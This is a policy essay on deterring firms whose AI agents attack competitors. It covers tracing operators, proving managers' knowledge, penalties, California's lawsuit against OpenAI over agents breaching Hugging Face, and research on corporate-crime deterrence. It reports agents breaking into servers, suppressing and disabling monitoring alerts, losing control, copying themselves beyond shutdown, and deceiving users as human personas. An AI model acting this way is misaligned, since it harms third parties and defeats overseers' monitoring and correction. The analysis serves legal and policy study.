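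When the suspect is a firm, investigators can also look at who used what the agents took. Anthropic says with high confidence that operators affiliated with Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, and that Alibaba used such material to train its Qwen models. If so, that training is much stronger evidence against Alibaba than the accounts used to collect the exchanges. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who looked only at accounts could have blamed the wrong firm. Anthropic competes with all three companies, which is a reason to test its evidence in court.

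Better tracing would reduce the penalty needed to deter an attack. If investigators in the opening example could trace 80 per cent of detected attacks instead of 50 per cent, p would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16. A penalty above about $563 million would then deter the raid, compared with $900 million before. This would also ease Coffee's deterrence trap, because a fine could deter a firm worth $600 million.

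### Agents that change hands or have no owner

An agent can copy itself, divide a job among the copies, bring in other companies' agents and shut down when it has finished. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the change.

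Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an agent's act to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which picks out an agent with stable goals so that the law can penalise the agent itself. Deterring deployers depends mainly on thin identification. Even honest users may resist it, because anyone who uses agents risks liability and so has a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace.

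The simplest remedy is registration. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that each running copy of an AI system could carry an identifier, which would tell an investigator whom to contact after an incident. Registration would help more with accidents and tolerated risks than with ordered attacks, because an attacker could remove the identifier. It would help more with both if banks, cloud companies and websites refused to deal with unregistered agents.

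Arbel and colleagues go further and propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AIs would run but identifiable humans would have to own. It would sign contracts and spend money with a secure digital certificate, and the law would ignore anything an AI tried to do in its name without one. Every certified act would be traceable to the owners. The A-corp could also be sued and lose its assets. The AIs running it would have a reason to avoid such losses, since agents need money and computing power for almost any goal.

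An agent breaking into a rival's network has no reason to show a certificate, though, so the scheme would catch attackers mainly through what they had to buy. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and look to laws that would require it for access to things such as computing power and American markets. A government or large firm with its own data centre could avoid some of those controls. Owners might also be front men with no money, a familiar problem with shell companies. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would rather ban businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime.

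Some agents might eventually have no owner to find. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe agents that could earn money, rent computers and copy themselves faster than anyone could shut the copies down. In April 2026 they thought such agents were possible in the near term but did not yet exist. One reason was that leading agents had completed only about 2.5 per cent of the freelance jobs in a test, far too few to cover their running costs, though agents have improved since then.

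Even a self-supporting agent would need someone to launch it. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share their income with the developer, and investigators could trace those payments. A firm that gave up both control of the agent and its income would gain little from launching it, unless its only aim was to damage a competitor.

### Proving what the leaders knew

Even after investigators have identified whose agents carried out the attack, the managers can still say that they asked for a market survey and the agents chose to break in. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* calls this a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm caused by machines whose behaviour their makers could not foresee. An agent cannot have a guilty mind in law, so the prosecutor has to prove that a person had one.

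How hard that is depends on the offence:

| Basis of liability | What the prosecutor must show | The deployer's likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The managers wanted the agents to break in | They wanted only a lawful survey |
| Knowledge | They were practically certain that the agents would break in | Earlier agents had rarely done so |
| Recklessness | They knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead | They believed that their safeguards worked |
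| Strict liability | The firm's agents broke in | The agents belonged to someone else |
| Imputing the agent's acts to the firm | The agents were doing the firm's work, for its benefit | The agents went beyond their task |

American courts have held companies responsible for their employees' crimes since a Supreme Court decision in 1909. A company is guilty if the employee was doing their job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. This rule transfers the employee's intent to the company along with the act. An AI agent has no such intent to transfer, so even if a court treated an agent's acts as its deployer's, the prosecutor would still have to prove the deployer's intent some other way.

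Civil claimants have an easier time. Under the American agency rules that Arbel and colleagues cite, an employer can be liable for carelessly choosing or supervising an agent, and for the agent's wrongs that the employer later approves. Those rules concern human agents, but a court could reach similar results for AI through ordinary negligence law.

Using an agent many times blurs the line between recklessness and knowledge. If an agent breaks into someone's server in one survey out of 50, a manager who orders a single survey takes a 2 per cent risk. A manager who orders 200 can expect about four break-ins, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 per cent. At least one break-in is then close to practically certain, although no one can predict which company will be the victim. A court might still call this recklessness, just as it would not usually say that a builder knowingly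 killed someone because large projects tend to involve deaths. But the benefits of building can justify that risk, and it is hard to see what would justify four break-ins.

The best evidence of intent is often what the deployer told the agents. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps and advertised the service as fully human. The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, so it could not plausibly blame the agents for that deception. The case is also a clear example of a firm knowingly deploying deceptive agents, although they targeted customers rather than rivals.

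Human supervision also provides evidence of what a deployer knew. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, CyberScoop counted at least four steps at which a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to work. The people who did this knew what the agent was doing. The system that Google found in 2026 had no such steps, but its builder would still struggle to offer an innocent explanation, because its function was to attack. A firm that gives a general-purpose agent a lawful task could offer one far more easily. As agents improve and need less supervision, it may therefore become especially hard to prove that such a firm tolerated a known risk.

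Agents tend to write down their plans, which human conspirators usually avoid. Most of what is known about the attack on Hugging Face comes from such records. They prove what the agents did, but a prosecutor would still have to show that a manager read them. The deployer also usually holds the records and may delete them before anyone asks for them.

Lawmakers could avoid these difficulties by requiring less proof. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict liability for users when the risk is common knowledge, and offences based on intent for those who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. In the opening example, suppose the 40 per cent chance of a sanction is the product of a 50 per cent chance of proving knowledge and an 80 per cent chance of a sanction once knowledge is proved. Removing the need to prove knowledge would double p to 0.2 and halve the necessary penalty to $450 million.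 Better tracing as well would reduce the penalty to about $281 million.

The gain could be smaller in practice. Lawmakers usually attach lighter penalties to offences that require no guilty mind, and American judges are reluctant to interpret serious crimes as requiring none. Strict liability also gives every deployer, careful or not, a stronger reason to hide its connection to its agents. If hiding cut the chance of tracing the deployer from 50 to 25 per cent, p would return to 0.1.

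### Insiders and compulsory reports

Employees can often supply the evidence that logs lack, such as who approved the raid and what the engineers had told that person. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had revealed 17 per cent of them. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, the figure was 41 per cent. The gap suggests that rewards help, though health care also differs from other industries in other ways. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases, but only for violations of securities law.

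Insiders can also be wrong. In 2017 a former Uber security employee alleged in a letter that the company had a team for stealing competitors' trade secrets. Waymo, a rival developer of self-driving cars, was suing Uber, and the judge postponed the trial so that Waymo could investigate the letter. Several of the people he accused denied the claims and sued him for libel, and they later settled. Prosecutors would want documents to support such a witness.

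Agents reduce the number of potential witnesses, but someone still has to set the agents up, pay for the computing and use the results. Agents may also create new witnesses. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes how agents could hire people online for physical jobs without telling them that they were helping to commit a crime. Those people would have the messages and payment records, and little reason to protect the deployer.

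The law protects few of these insiders specifically. California's SB 53 covers employees of large AI developers whose work involves serious safety risks, so an analyst at a retailer that uses agents against its competitors would have to rely on general whistleblower laws.

Compulsory incident reporting has a similar gap, because the duty falls on developers. A retailer whose agents quietly copied a competitor's files would not have to report it. Requiring victims to report may help more. EU rules give many important organisations 24 hours to warn the authorities of a significant cyber incident, and officials who compare several victims' reports may recognise an operator that no single victim could.

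A deliberate attacker will not report itself, but prosecutors may find it easier to prove a cover-up than an attack. In 2022 an American jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after he hid a theft of the company's data. Uber was the victim of that theft, but similar charges could work against managers who hide what their own firm's AI agents have done.

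Reports also create a record of what a firm knew. A developer that has reported one break-in by its agents can hardly claim that the next was unforeseeable. This gives managers a reason not to investigate, because a firm that never looks has no damaging records. To remove that advantage, lawmakers would have to penalise a failure to monitor agents at least as heavily as whatever the monitoring would have revealed.

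## Penalties and liability for firms

Once a court has established who ran the agents and what the managers knew, it can take the firm's money, change how the firm works or send people to prison. Each of these sanctions increases S, the losses that others impose on the deployer, by an amount that depends on different factors. One way a court can take money is disgorgement, an order to give up the profit made from a violation.

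| Penalty | What it adds to S | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | A set amount per violation | Trivial for a very large firm |
| Fine tied to turnover | A share of the firm's sales | Unrelated to what the firm gained |
| Damages | The victim's loss, sometimes multiplied | The victim has to sue and prove the loss |
| Disgorgement | The profit from the violation | Cannot exceed the gain |
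| Court-ordered changes | The cost of complying, plus lost or delayed sales | Usually come after the harm |
| Exclusion from public contracts | The profit on future government work | Harmless to a firm with no such work |
| Prison for executives | A heavy cost to the person, little to the firm | Prosecutors must prove that person's guilt |

Court orders can also raise p and reduce G. Making a firm keep full logs of what its agents do raises p, because investigators can trace its next attack more easily. Taking away what the firm stole reduces G. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models that it had built from customers' photos. An AI developer that had trained its best model on answers from a rival's model would probably fear having to delete it more than most fines.

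### Why giving back the profit is not enough

Disgorgement seems to remove the reason for an attack, but it does so only if the firm is sure to pay. The raiding firm in the opening example gains $100 million, expects $10 million in damage from its own agents and faces a one-in-ten chance of a sanction. If the sanction is to hand back the $100 million, the expected penalty is only $10 million, and the firm still comes out $80 million ahead on average. S now equals G, so the firm will deploy its agents if:

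G − K > p × G, which is the same as p < 1 − K/G

With these figures, disgorgement alone deters the raid only if the chance of a sanction is above 90 per cent. If the agents posed no danger to the firm, even a 99 per cent chance would not be enough. Courts may also let the firm deduct its legitimate expenses, as the US Supreme Court did for securities cases in 2020. To deter the raid, a court has to take several times the gain, and a higher multiple when a sanction is less likely.

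### The largest fines available today

The table applies the main penalties to a firm with $20 billion in annual revenue that gains $100 million from a violation. OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $20 billion by the end of 2025.

| Law | Highest fine for a firm | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1m per violation | $1m |
| New York RAISE Act | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | $1m, then $3m |
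| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $600m |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35m, whichever is higher | $1.4bn |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Usually $500,000 per felony, or twice the gain or loss | $200m |
| US law on trade-secret theft | $5m or three times the value of the secret | $300m |

The California and New York fines are tiny for the companies they cover. Both states' main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine equals about 18 hours of revenue for a company at that threshold, and 26 minutes for one with $20 billion in revenue. But these fines are for missing reports and broken safety promises, and a company might obey such rules because compliance costs little. The annual audits in Illinois may deter more than a larger fine would,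 because they raise the chance that somebody finds a violation.

The EU's fines grow with a firm's revenue, so a 3 per cent fine would be substantial even for Alphabet, at about $12 billion on revenue of about $400 billion. The European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. But fines based on turnover ignore what a firm gains by breaking the law. A company with $500 million in sales would face a maximum fine of roughly $40 million for a banned practice, which could not deter it from a violation that would gain it $100 million, even if punishment were certain.

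The older American laws on hacking and trade secrets do better here, because their fines rise with the gain or the value of the secret. Suppose a court fines the raiding firm $300 million for stealing a secret worth $100 million. The victim can also sue for its loss and, if the theft was wilful, for up to twice as much again. If the loss was $100 million, that could add another $300 million and bring the total to $600 million. This is less than the $900 million needed to deter the firm at a one-in-ten chance of punishment. But if better tracing raised that chance to 16 per cent, the expected penalty would be $96 million, just above the firm's net gain of $90 million. Existing American maximums could therefore deter ordered raids if enforcement improved and judges were willing to impose them in full.

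### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI is the first large test of how much a government can make a company pay after its agents attack someone else. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026 against OpenAI Group PBC, which develops the models, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Bonta alleges inadequate safeguards and deception, not a deliberate attack, so a victory would show what the law can do about risks that firms tolerate, but would be only indirect evidence about firms that order an attack.

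The state relies on two general laws that long predate AI agents. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law, as Xinhua explains, covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that anyone with a computer connected to the internet is now exposed to OpenAI's experiments.

The allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" supports both claims. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings, the safeguards it left out and the warning signs it missed make a fairly strong case that OpenAI could have expected some break-in. OpenAI can reply that nobody could have predicted this attack, in which hundreds of agents cooperated against a particular company. Under negligence law, it is usually enough that the general kind of harm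 was foreseeable, but the state has to make its case under unfair competition and nuisance law, where that may not decide the outcome.

The claim of deception rests partly on the complaint's allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to the state. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites the company's own research, in which OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is legally risky. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of secrecy. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the allegation that the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted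 copies of a few dozen messages. If judges punish that kind of response severely enough, developers will see more risk in hiding incidents than in reporting them.

OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. That is a reason to regulate the whole industry, but it is a weak defence, because a court can find that a whole industry has been careless. In 1932, an American appeal court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most of the industry had none either.

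California's lawsuit against OpenAI has hardly begun, and the court has not yet tested the accusation. Attorney General Bonta repeated it in a weekly newsletter on 22 November, writing that the company had "disregarded red flags" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

### What the case could cost OpenAI

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, a $900 million penalty would require 360,000 violations by one defendant, or 180,000 by each of the two. The $900 million comes from the hypothetical raid and is used only for comparison, not as an estimate of what OpenAI should pay.

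The total depends on what the judge counts. Eighty losses of control would cost each defendant $200,000. If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face committed a separate violation, the penalty would be $1.75 million. But misleading statements can reach far more people than an attack does. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, after counting about 275,000 violations under two laws at $1,250 each. An appeal court reduced the sum to $302 million. A total of 360,000 violations is therefore conceivable if the judge counts each misleading communication, but counting attacks would produce a far smaller number.

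Disgorgement does not depend on the number of violations. The state wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and if a judge decided that unsafe testing had earned the company an extra $200 million, that order alone would equal the penalties for 80,000 violations. Such a profit would be hard to show, because the attack earned OpenAI nothing and the company was still losing money in 2025. Bonta would probably have to prove that skipping precautions got particular products to market sooner, and then put a value on the time saved.

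An injunction could cost a firm the most. Suppose a new model would earn OpenAI $2 billion a year, and a judge delays it for three months until the company has rebuilt its testing systems. The delay would cost about $500 million, as much as the penalties for 200,000 violations, and give competitors time to catch up. In a separate case, Florida's attorney general asked a court on 28 September for a similar order, which would temporarily stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). A company racing its competitors may take the threat of a three-month halt more seriously than a fine it can pay out of a week's sales.

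California's nuisance claim could also lead to a large bill for repairs. In 2014 a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead paint from Californian homes. An appeal court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. It is unclear whether a court would treat risky AI experiments like lead paint. One difference is that lead paint stays in a home until someone removes it, while OpenAI says it has already strengthened the safeguards that failed.

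Injunctions are hard to administer because the judge must decide what a safe test looks like and then check that OpenAI is running one. The company can comply with a vague order without making its tests safe, while a very detailed order may require methods that are out of date within months.

### The nonprofit's suit

In a smaller, earlier case, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued the same two defendants on 29 September. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* quotes LASST's argument that OpenAI had "straightforwardly violated California law". LASST accuses the company of breaking the state's computer-crime statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. It wants an order forbidding OpenAI to do so again, directly or through agents, but is not seeking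 damages.

The suit will test a new Californian rule that bears on the "responsibility gap". Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on this rule to attribute the agents' conduct to OpenAI. But OpenAI can still argue that it did not "knowingly" cause anything, because it did not know its agents were entering Hugging Face's servers. If the judge accepts that argument, the new rule will mainly help plaintiffs whose claims do not require proof of knowledge or intent.

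LASST must also show that it suffered an injury of its own. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar diversion of staff time as an injury in 2023, which makes LASST's claim more plausible. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing. Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for computing and a full record of what the agents did, but as of July OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to The Next Web. Companies in the same industry often need one another as customers, suppliers or partners, so the threat of damages may be weakest between the firms most likely to harm each other. Public prosecutors and outside groups can fill some of that gap if the law gives them standing to sue.

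### Harm larger than the firm

Coffee's deterrence trap applies to damages as well as fines. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs agents with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $10 million. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would save society $50 million a year but save the company only $5 million, so a purely self-interested company would not buy it.

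Wealthy firms can deliberately limit their liability for risky agents by running them through a subsidiary with few assets. American courts sometimes make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts, but they usually require evidence of abuse.

Compulsory insurance is one answer. If the company in the example had to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be about $100 million a year, and the safeguard would reduce it to $50 million. The company would now buy the safeguard, because it costs $30 million and saves $50 million. The United States already does something similar for nuclear power. Each large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance, and reactor owners contribute to a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion.

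An insurance scheme works only if insurers can tell a safe deployer from a dangerous one. Nuclear insurers have decades of records from a few hundred similar reactors, while AI agents change every few months. An insurer that cannot judge the risk will charge every company the same, so adding safeguards won't lower a company's premium. Insurance also does little about attacks that a firm orders itself. California forbids insurers to cover a policyholder's wilful wrongdoing, because a firm could otherwise insure itself against its own crimes.

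Another answer is to charge firms for disasters that nearly happened. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have caused a loss too large to compensate. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion takes a 1-in-100,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster. A court could never collect $900 billion of that, so the expected shortfall is $9 million. If the same conduct has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident that ends in court, then punitive damages of $900 million for each such accident would make up the difference:

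($900 billion × 0.00001) ÷ 0.01 = $900 million

The proposal would penalize a firm while it can still pay, and the attack on Hugging Face is the kind of warning it is meant to address. But the size of the damages depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. If the risk of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the damages would be $9 billion. A jury would have to choose between experts who disagreed by a factor of ten or more. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for actual harm. If the smaller accident cost its victim $10 million, punitive damages would normally have to stay below $100 million. Legislators might avoid this limit by writing a penalty for near misses into statute.

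### Managers decide and shareholders pay

A heavy fine on the firm may hardly worry the executive who approved the raid for a $2 million bonus. Suppose a court has a one-in-ten chance of punishing the firm, and in a third of those cases also punishes the executive. The executive then faces about a 3.3 per cent chance of punishment, and only a penalty worth more than $60 million would outweigh the bonus. Few executives could pay that, so the threat of prison matters. American law already allows up to five years in prison for a first offence of hacking for financial gain, and up to ten for stealing trade secrets.

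However, prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew, and agents make that harder. Some lawmakers have avoided this problem by making people liable because of the position they held. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to correct the problem but had not. Park was fined $250. Courts have been reluctant to attach long prison terms to such convictions, and many people would think it unjust to jail a manager for something an agent did without the manager's knowledge.

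Civil suits require less proof than criminal cases. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's marketing of ChatGPT and the harm it allegedly did to users. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Cybersecurity and Reactions from the Trump Administration* notes that the state wants to hold Altman personally liable. Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge returned the case to Florida's own courts in September. The case concerns a chatbot rather than an attack by agents, but a judgment against Altman would show other executives that they may have to pay damages themselves. The effect would be smaller if the company or its insurer paid on Altman's behalf, so lawmakers who want personal liability to deter executives would also have to restrict such payments.

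Coffee's 1981 article proposes an equity fine, in which a convicted company issues new shares and gives them to a fund for victims. The company would keep its cash, so employees would be less likely to lose their jobs. The fine could also be larger than a cash fine, because a company's shares are often worth far more than its cash. It would reduce the value of managers' own shares and options, though an executive who had already sold theirs and left would avoid the loss.

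If the law made a firm's head of agent safety personally liable for every failure, careful candidates might refuse the job and less careful ones might accept it. Managers might also stop asking questions in writing. A narrower rule that punished executives for approving an attack, ignoring a specific warning or hiding an incident would do less harm, but it would again require proof of what they knew.

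### Governments that need the firm

Excluding a firm from public contracts could cost it far more than a fine, but it also deprives the government of a supplier. In June 2025 the US Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. If the armed forces come to rely on a company's agents, officials will hesitate to exclude it, and US procurement rules give them wide discretion not to. Officials may exclude a firm only to protect the government's interests, usually for no more than three years, and the head of an agency can make exceptions.

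Banking offers a precedent. In 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted failures that had let drug cartels launder money, and paid $1.9 billion to avoid prosecution. Republican staff of a congressional committee later found that senior Justice Department officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank, partly because the officials feared the effect on the financial system. A firm that expects this treatment can ignore the penalties that might destroy it and treat the rest as a business expense.

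Having several enforcers with different interests helps. California can sue OpenAI even if the Pentagon would rather it didn't, and Boone counts at least eight other states that were already suing over harm to ChatGPT's users. But California has its own interests. When Bonta allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, one of the company's commitments in return was to stay in the state. Governments could also protect their freedom to punish a supplier by buying from more than one, though this would cost more in ordinary years.

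### Deterring useful work

The most common objection to heavier penalties is that firms would abandon work that benefits everyone. If a company risks ruin whenever a safety test like OpenAI's goes wrong, it may run fewer tests and know less about the models it sells.

The objection has some force because a firm rarely collects all the benefits of its work. Suppose agents that search hospital software for weaknesses would prevent $100 million in harm, earn their developer $10 million and have a 1 per cent chance of causing a $2 billion accident. The expected harm is $20 million, so society would gain $80 million on average. If the developer had to pay for every accident, it would lose $10 million on average and cancel the project.

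Lawmakers could deal with this by paying developers for the public benefit or by excusing those that took specified precautions. Excusing them costs the government less, but officials would have to know which precautions work, and OpenAI itself mistakenly thought its test was isolated from the internet.

When a firm orders its AI agents to raid a competitor, lawmakers can make the penalty heavy enough to offset the chance of escaping detection, since the raid has no public benefit for the penalty to discourage. For tolerated risks, they have more reason to keep the expected penalty close to the expected harm, because a heavier one could discourage useful activity. This approach is risky when a court cannot tell the two apart. A firm that planned a raid will say that a test went wrong, which will make firms worry that they won't be believed when that is what happened.

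## What studies of corporate crime show about deterrence

The calculations so far depend on the assumption that companies offend less when the expected penalty rises. Too few firms are known to have used AI agents illegally to test this on them. But researchers have studied for decades whether companies pollute less, fix fewer prices or publish more honest accounts when governments threaten and punish them. They have found weak evidence that punishment alone deters companies, and somewhat better evidence for inspections and combinations of measures.

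### Two reviews of the research

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched 41 databases and other sources for studies of legal measures against corporate crime. They sorted the studies by type of measure, by what they studied (individuals, companies, regions or something else), and by whether they followed their subjects over time. Only 19 of the resulting 40 categories contained enough studies to calculate an average effect.

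The table shows averages for companies from studies that looked at a single period. Positive numbers mean less offending. Correlations and differences between groups are on separate scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

| Measure | Type of result | Studies | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punishment, such as fines | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
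| Punishment, such as fines | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Difference between groups | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Several measures together | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Of the 25 average effects in the whole review, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, and none of those four was for laws or punishment alone. Even the significant effects could be small. A correlation of 0.11 means that the combined measures account for about 1 per cent of the variation in offending between companies.

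These results do not prove that punishment fails, because an interval from −1.10 to 1.50 includes both a large deterrent effect and a large worsening of companies' behaviour. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Inspectors often visit firms they already suspect, and the more they visit, the more violations they record. A study can therefore find that heavily inspected firms offend more even if every inspection improves their behaviour. That may explain why the correlations for regulatory policy were slightly negative. Simpson and colleagues suggest that too much regulation might provoke defiance, though they call this conjecture.

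There are also reasons to doubt the positive results. Studies of punishment that ignored other influences on offending found larger effects than studies that controlled for them. Older studies found larger effects than newer ones in all but one of the types compared, perhaps because their methods were weaker.

Two years later, four of the same researchers published a second analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, though not in every type of study. Combined measures reduced offending by both individuals and companies.

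The reviews' apparent disagreement about regulation comes partly from how the researchers summarised similar evidence. The 2014 review concludes that regulation has a consistent effect only on individuals, but this overlooks the large, significant effect on companies that the same review found across eight studies, shown in the table. The second review doesn't independently confirm the first, because they share some authors and probably many studies. The 2014 review's evidence ends before 2012. The team planned to update it every five years, but no update seems to have followed.

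The criminologist John Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, found the later conclusions credible and thought inspections were particularly important because they make detection more likely. The findings suit his long-standing argument for combining persuasion with gradually tougher penalties, but they do not establish which combination works best.

Nearly half of the effect sizes in the 2014 review concerned environmental offences. A factory may exceed its pollution permit through carelessness, so these findings probably apply more to firms that tolerate risky agents than to firms that order attacks. Where firms tolerate risks, the findings give some support to measures such as Illinois's annual audits of large developers.

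### How much fraud comes to light

Inspections can deter only if they find wrongdoing, and most corporate fraud may never be found. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated the hidden share in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023) by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American listed companies. After Enron's fraud emerged in late 2001, those companies had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched them for more fraud.

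The economists counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, assuming that both groups had been equally likely to cheat and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's clients. The normal detection rate is then:

detection rate = share of other companies exposed ÷ share of former Andersen clients exposed

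For example, if fraud came to light at 1 per cent of the other companies and 3 per cent of Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be one in three. The economists' best estimate was also one in three, with a 95 per cent interval from 24 to 45 per cent. The true detection rate may be lower, because even the intense scrutiny of Andersen's former clients probably missed some frauds.

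Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of misconduct from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients had been less honest than other companies to begin with. The two groups also had similar rates of exposed misconduct between 2004 and 2006, once the scrutiny had faded. However, the study counts allegations that companies settled and accounts they had to correct as fraud, so some cases may have involved no intent to deceive.

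Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Zhou's *Fraud Power Laws* cites estimates of 10 to 22 per cent for misreporting. If either is roughly right, many large companies knowingly take legal risks despite having lawyers, auditors and valuable reputations.

The opening example assumed that investigators detect half of all raids. If they detected only a third, the penalty needed to deter the raiding firm would rise from $900 million to $1.35 billion. Accounting fraud may be a poor guide to hacking, though, because every listed company must have its accounts audited but nobody has to examine what its agents do to other companies.

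### What cartels gain and what they pay

Price-fixing cartels resemble a raid ordered by a state or firm more closely than pollution does, because their members act deliberately and secretly to take money from a particular market. *Developing More Vigorous Anti Cartel Enforcement by Promoting Deterrence* (Harrington 2022) argues that public authorities and private plaintiffs systematically deter too few cartels.

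Cartels can be very profitable. The American Antitrust Institute (2013), which campaigns for stronger competition law, reported a survey by John Connor and Robert Lande of 1,517 estimates of how much cartels had raised prices. The median increase was 23.3 per cent. The mean was higher, at 49 per cent, because a few cartels raised prices much more than the rest.

When American judges fine a company for taking part in a cartel, sentencing guidelines tell them to start from 20 per cent of the affected sales instead of the actual loss (American Antitrust Institute, 2014). They can then multiply that amount by up to four, depending on how blameworthy the company was.

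Suppose a cartel sells goods that would cost $1 billion in a competitive market, and raises the price by the median 23.3 per cent without losing sales. It gains $233 million, and the starting point for its fine is 20 per cent of its $1.233 billion in sales, or about $247 million. That would be enough to deter it if punishment were certain. With a one-in-three chance of punishment, the expected fine is $82 million, so the fine would have to exceed $699 million, or about 57 per cent of sales, to deter the cartel. Judges could impose such a fine, because the guidelines allow up to 80 per cent.

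*Predictability of DOJ Cartel Fines* (Connor and Miller, 2018) examined companies fined in the United States for taking part in international cartels between 1996 and early 2010. Fines rose with the harm the cartel had done. Becker's theory says they should also be heavier when detection is less likely, but they did not vary with the chance of detection. A court that treated AI agents the same way would fine a well-hidden raid no more heavily than an easily detected one that did the same harm.

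Besides the fines a cartel faces in the United States, its victims can sue for three times their losses and its managers can go to prison. American and European fines have both grown, and the European total rose almost fivefold between 1995–2004 and 2005–2014. Many cartels still form, so penalties don't deter all of them. Harrington concludes that penalties are obviously too low, but the number of cartels that still form doesn't show how many more there would be without penalties.

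### Immunity for the first to confess

Competition authorities often catch cartels by turning their members against each other. Since 1993 the United States has automatically given immunity from prosecution to the first company that confesses before an investigation begins. In a cartel of vitamin makers, Rhône-Poulenc cooperated and paid no American fine, while Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million and BASF $225 million.

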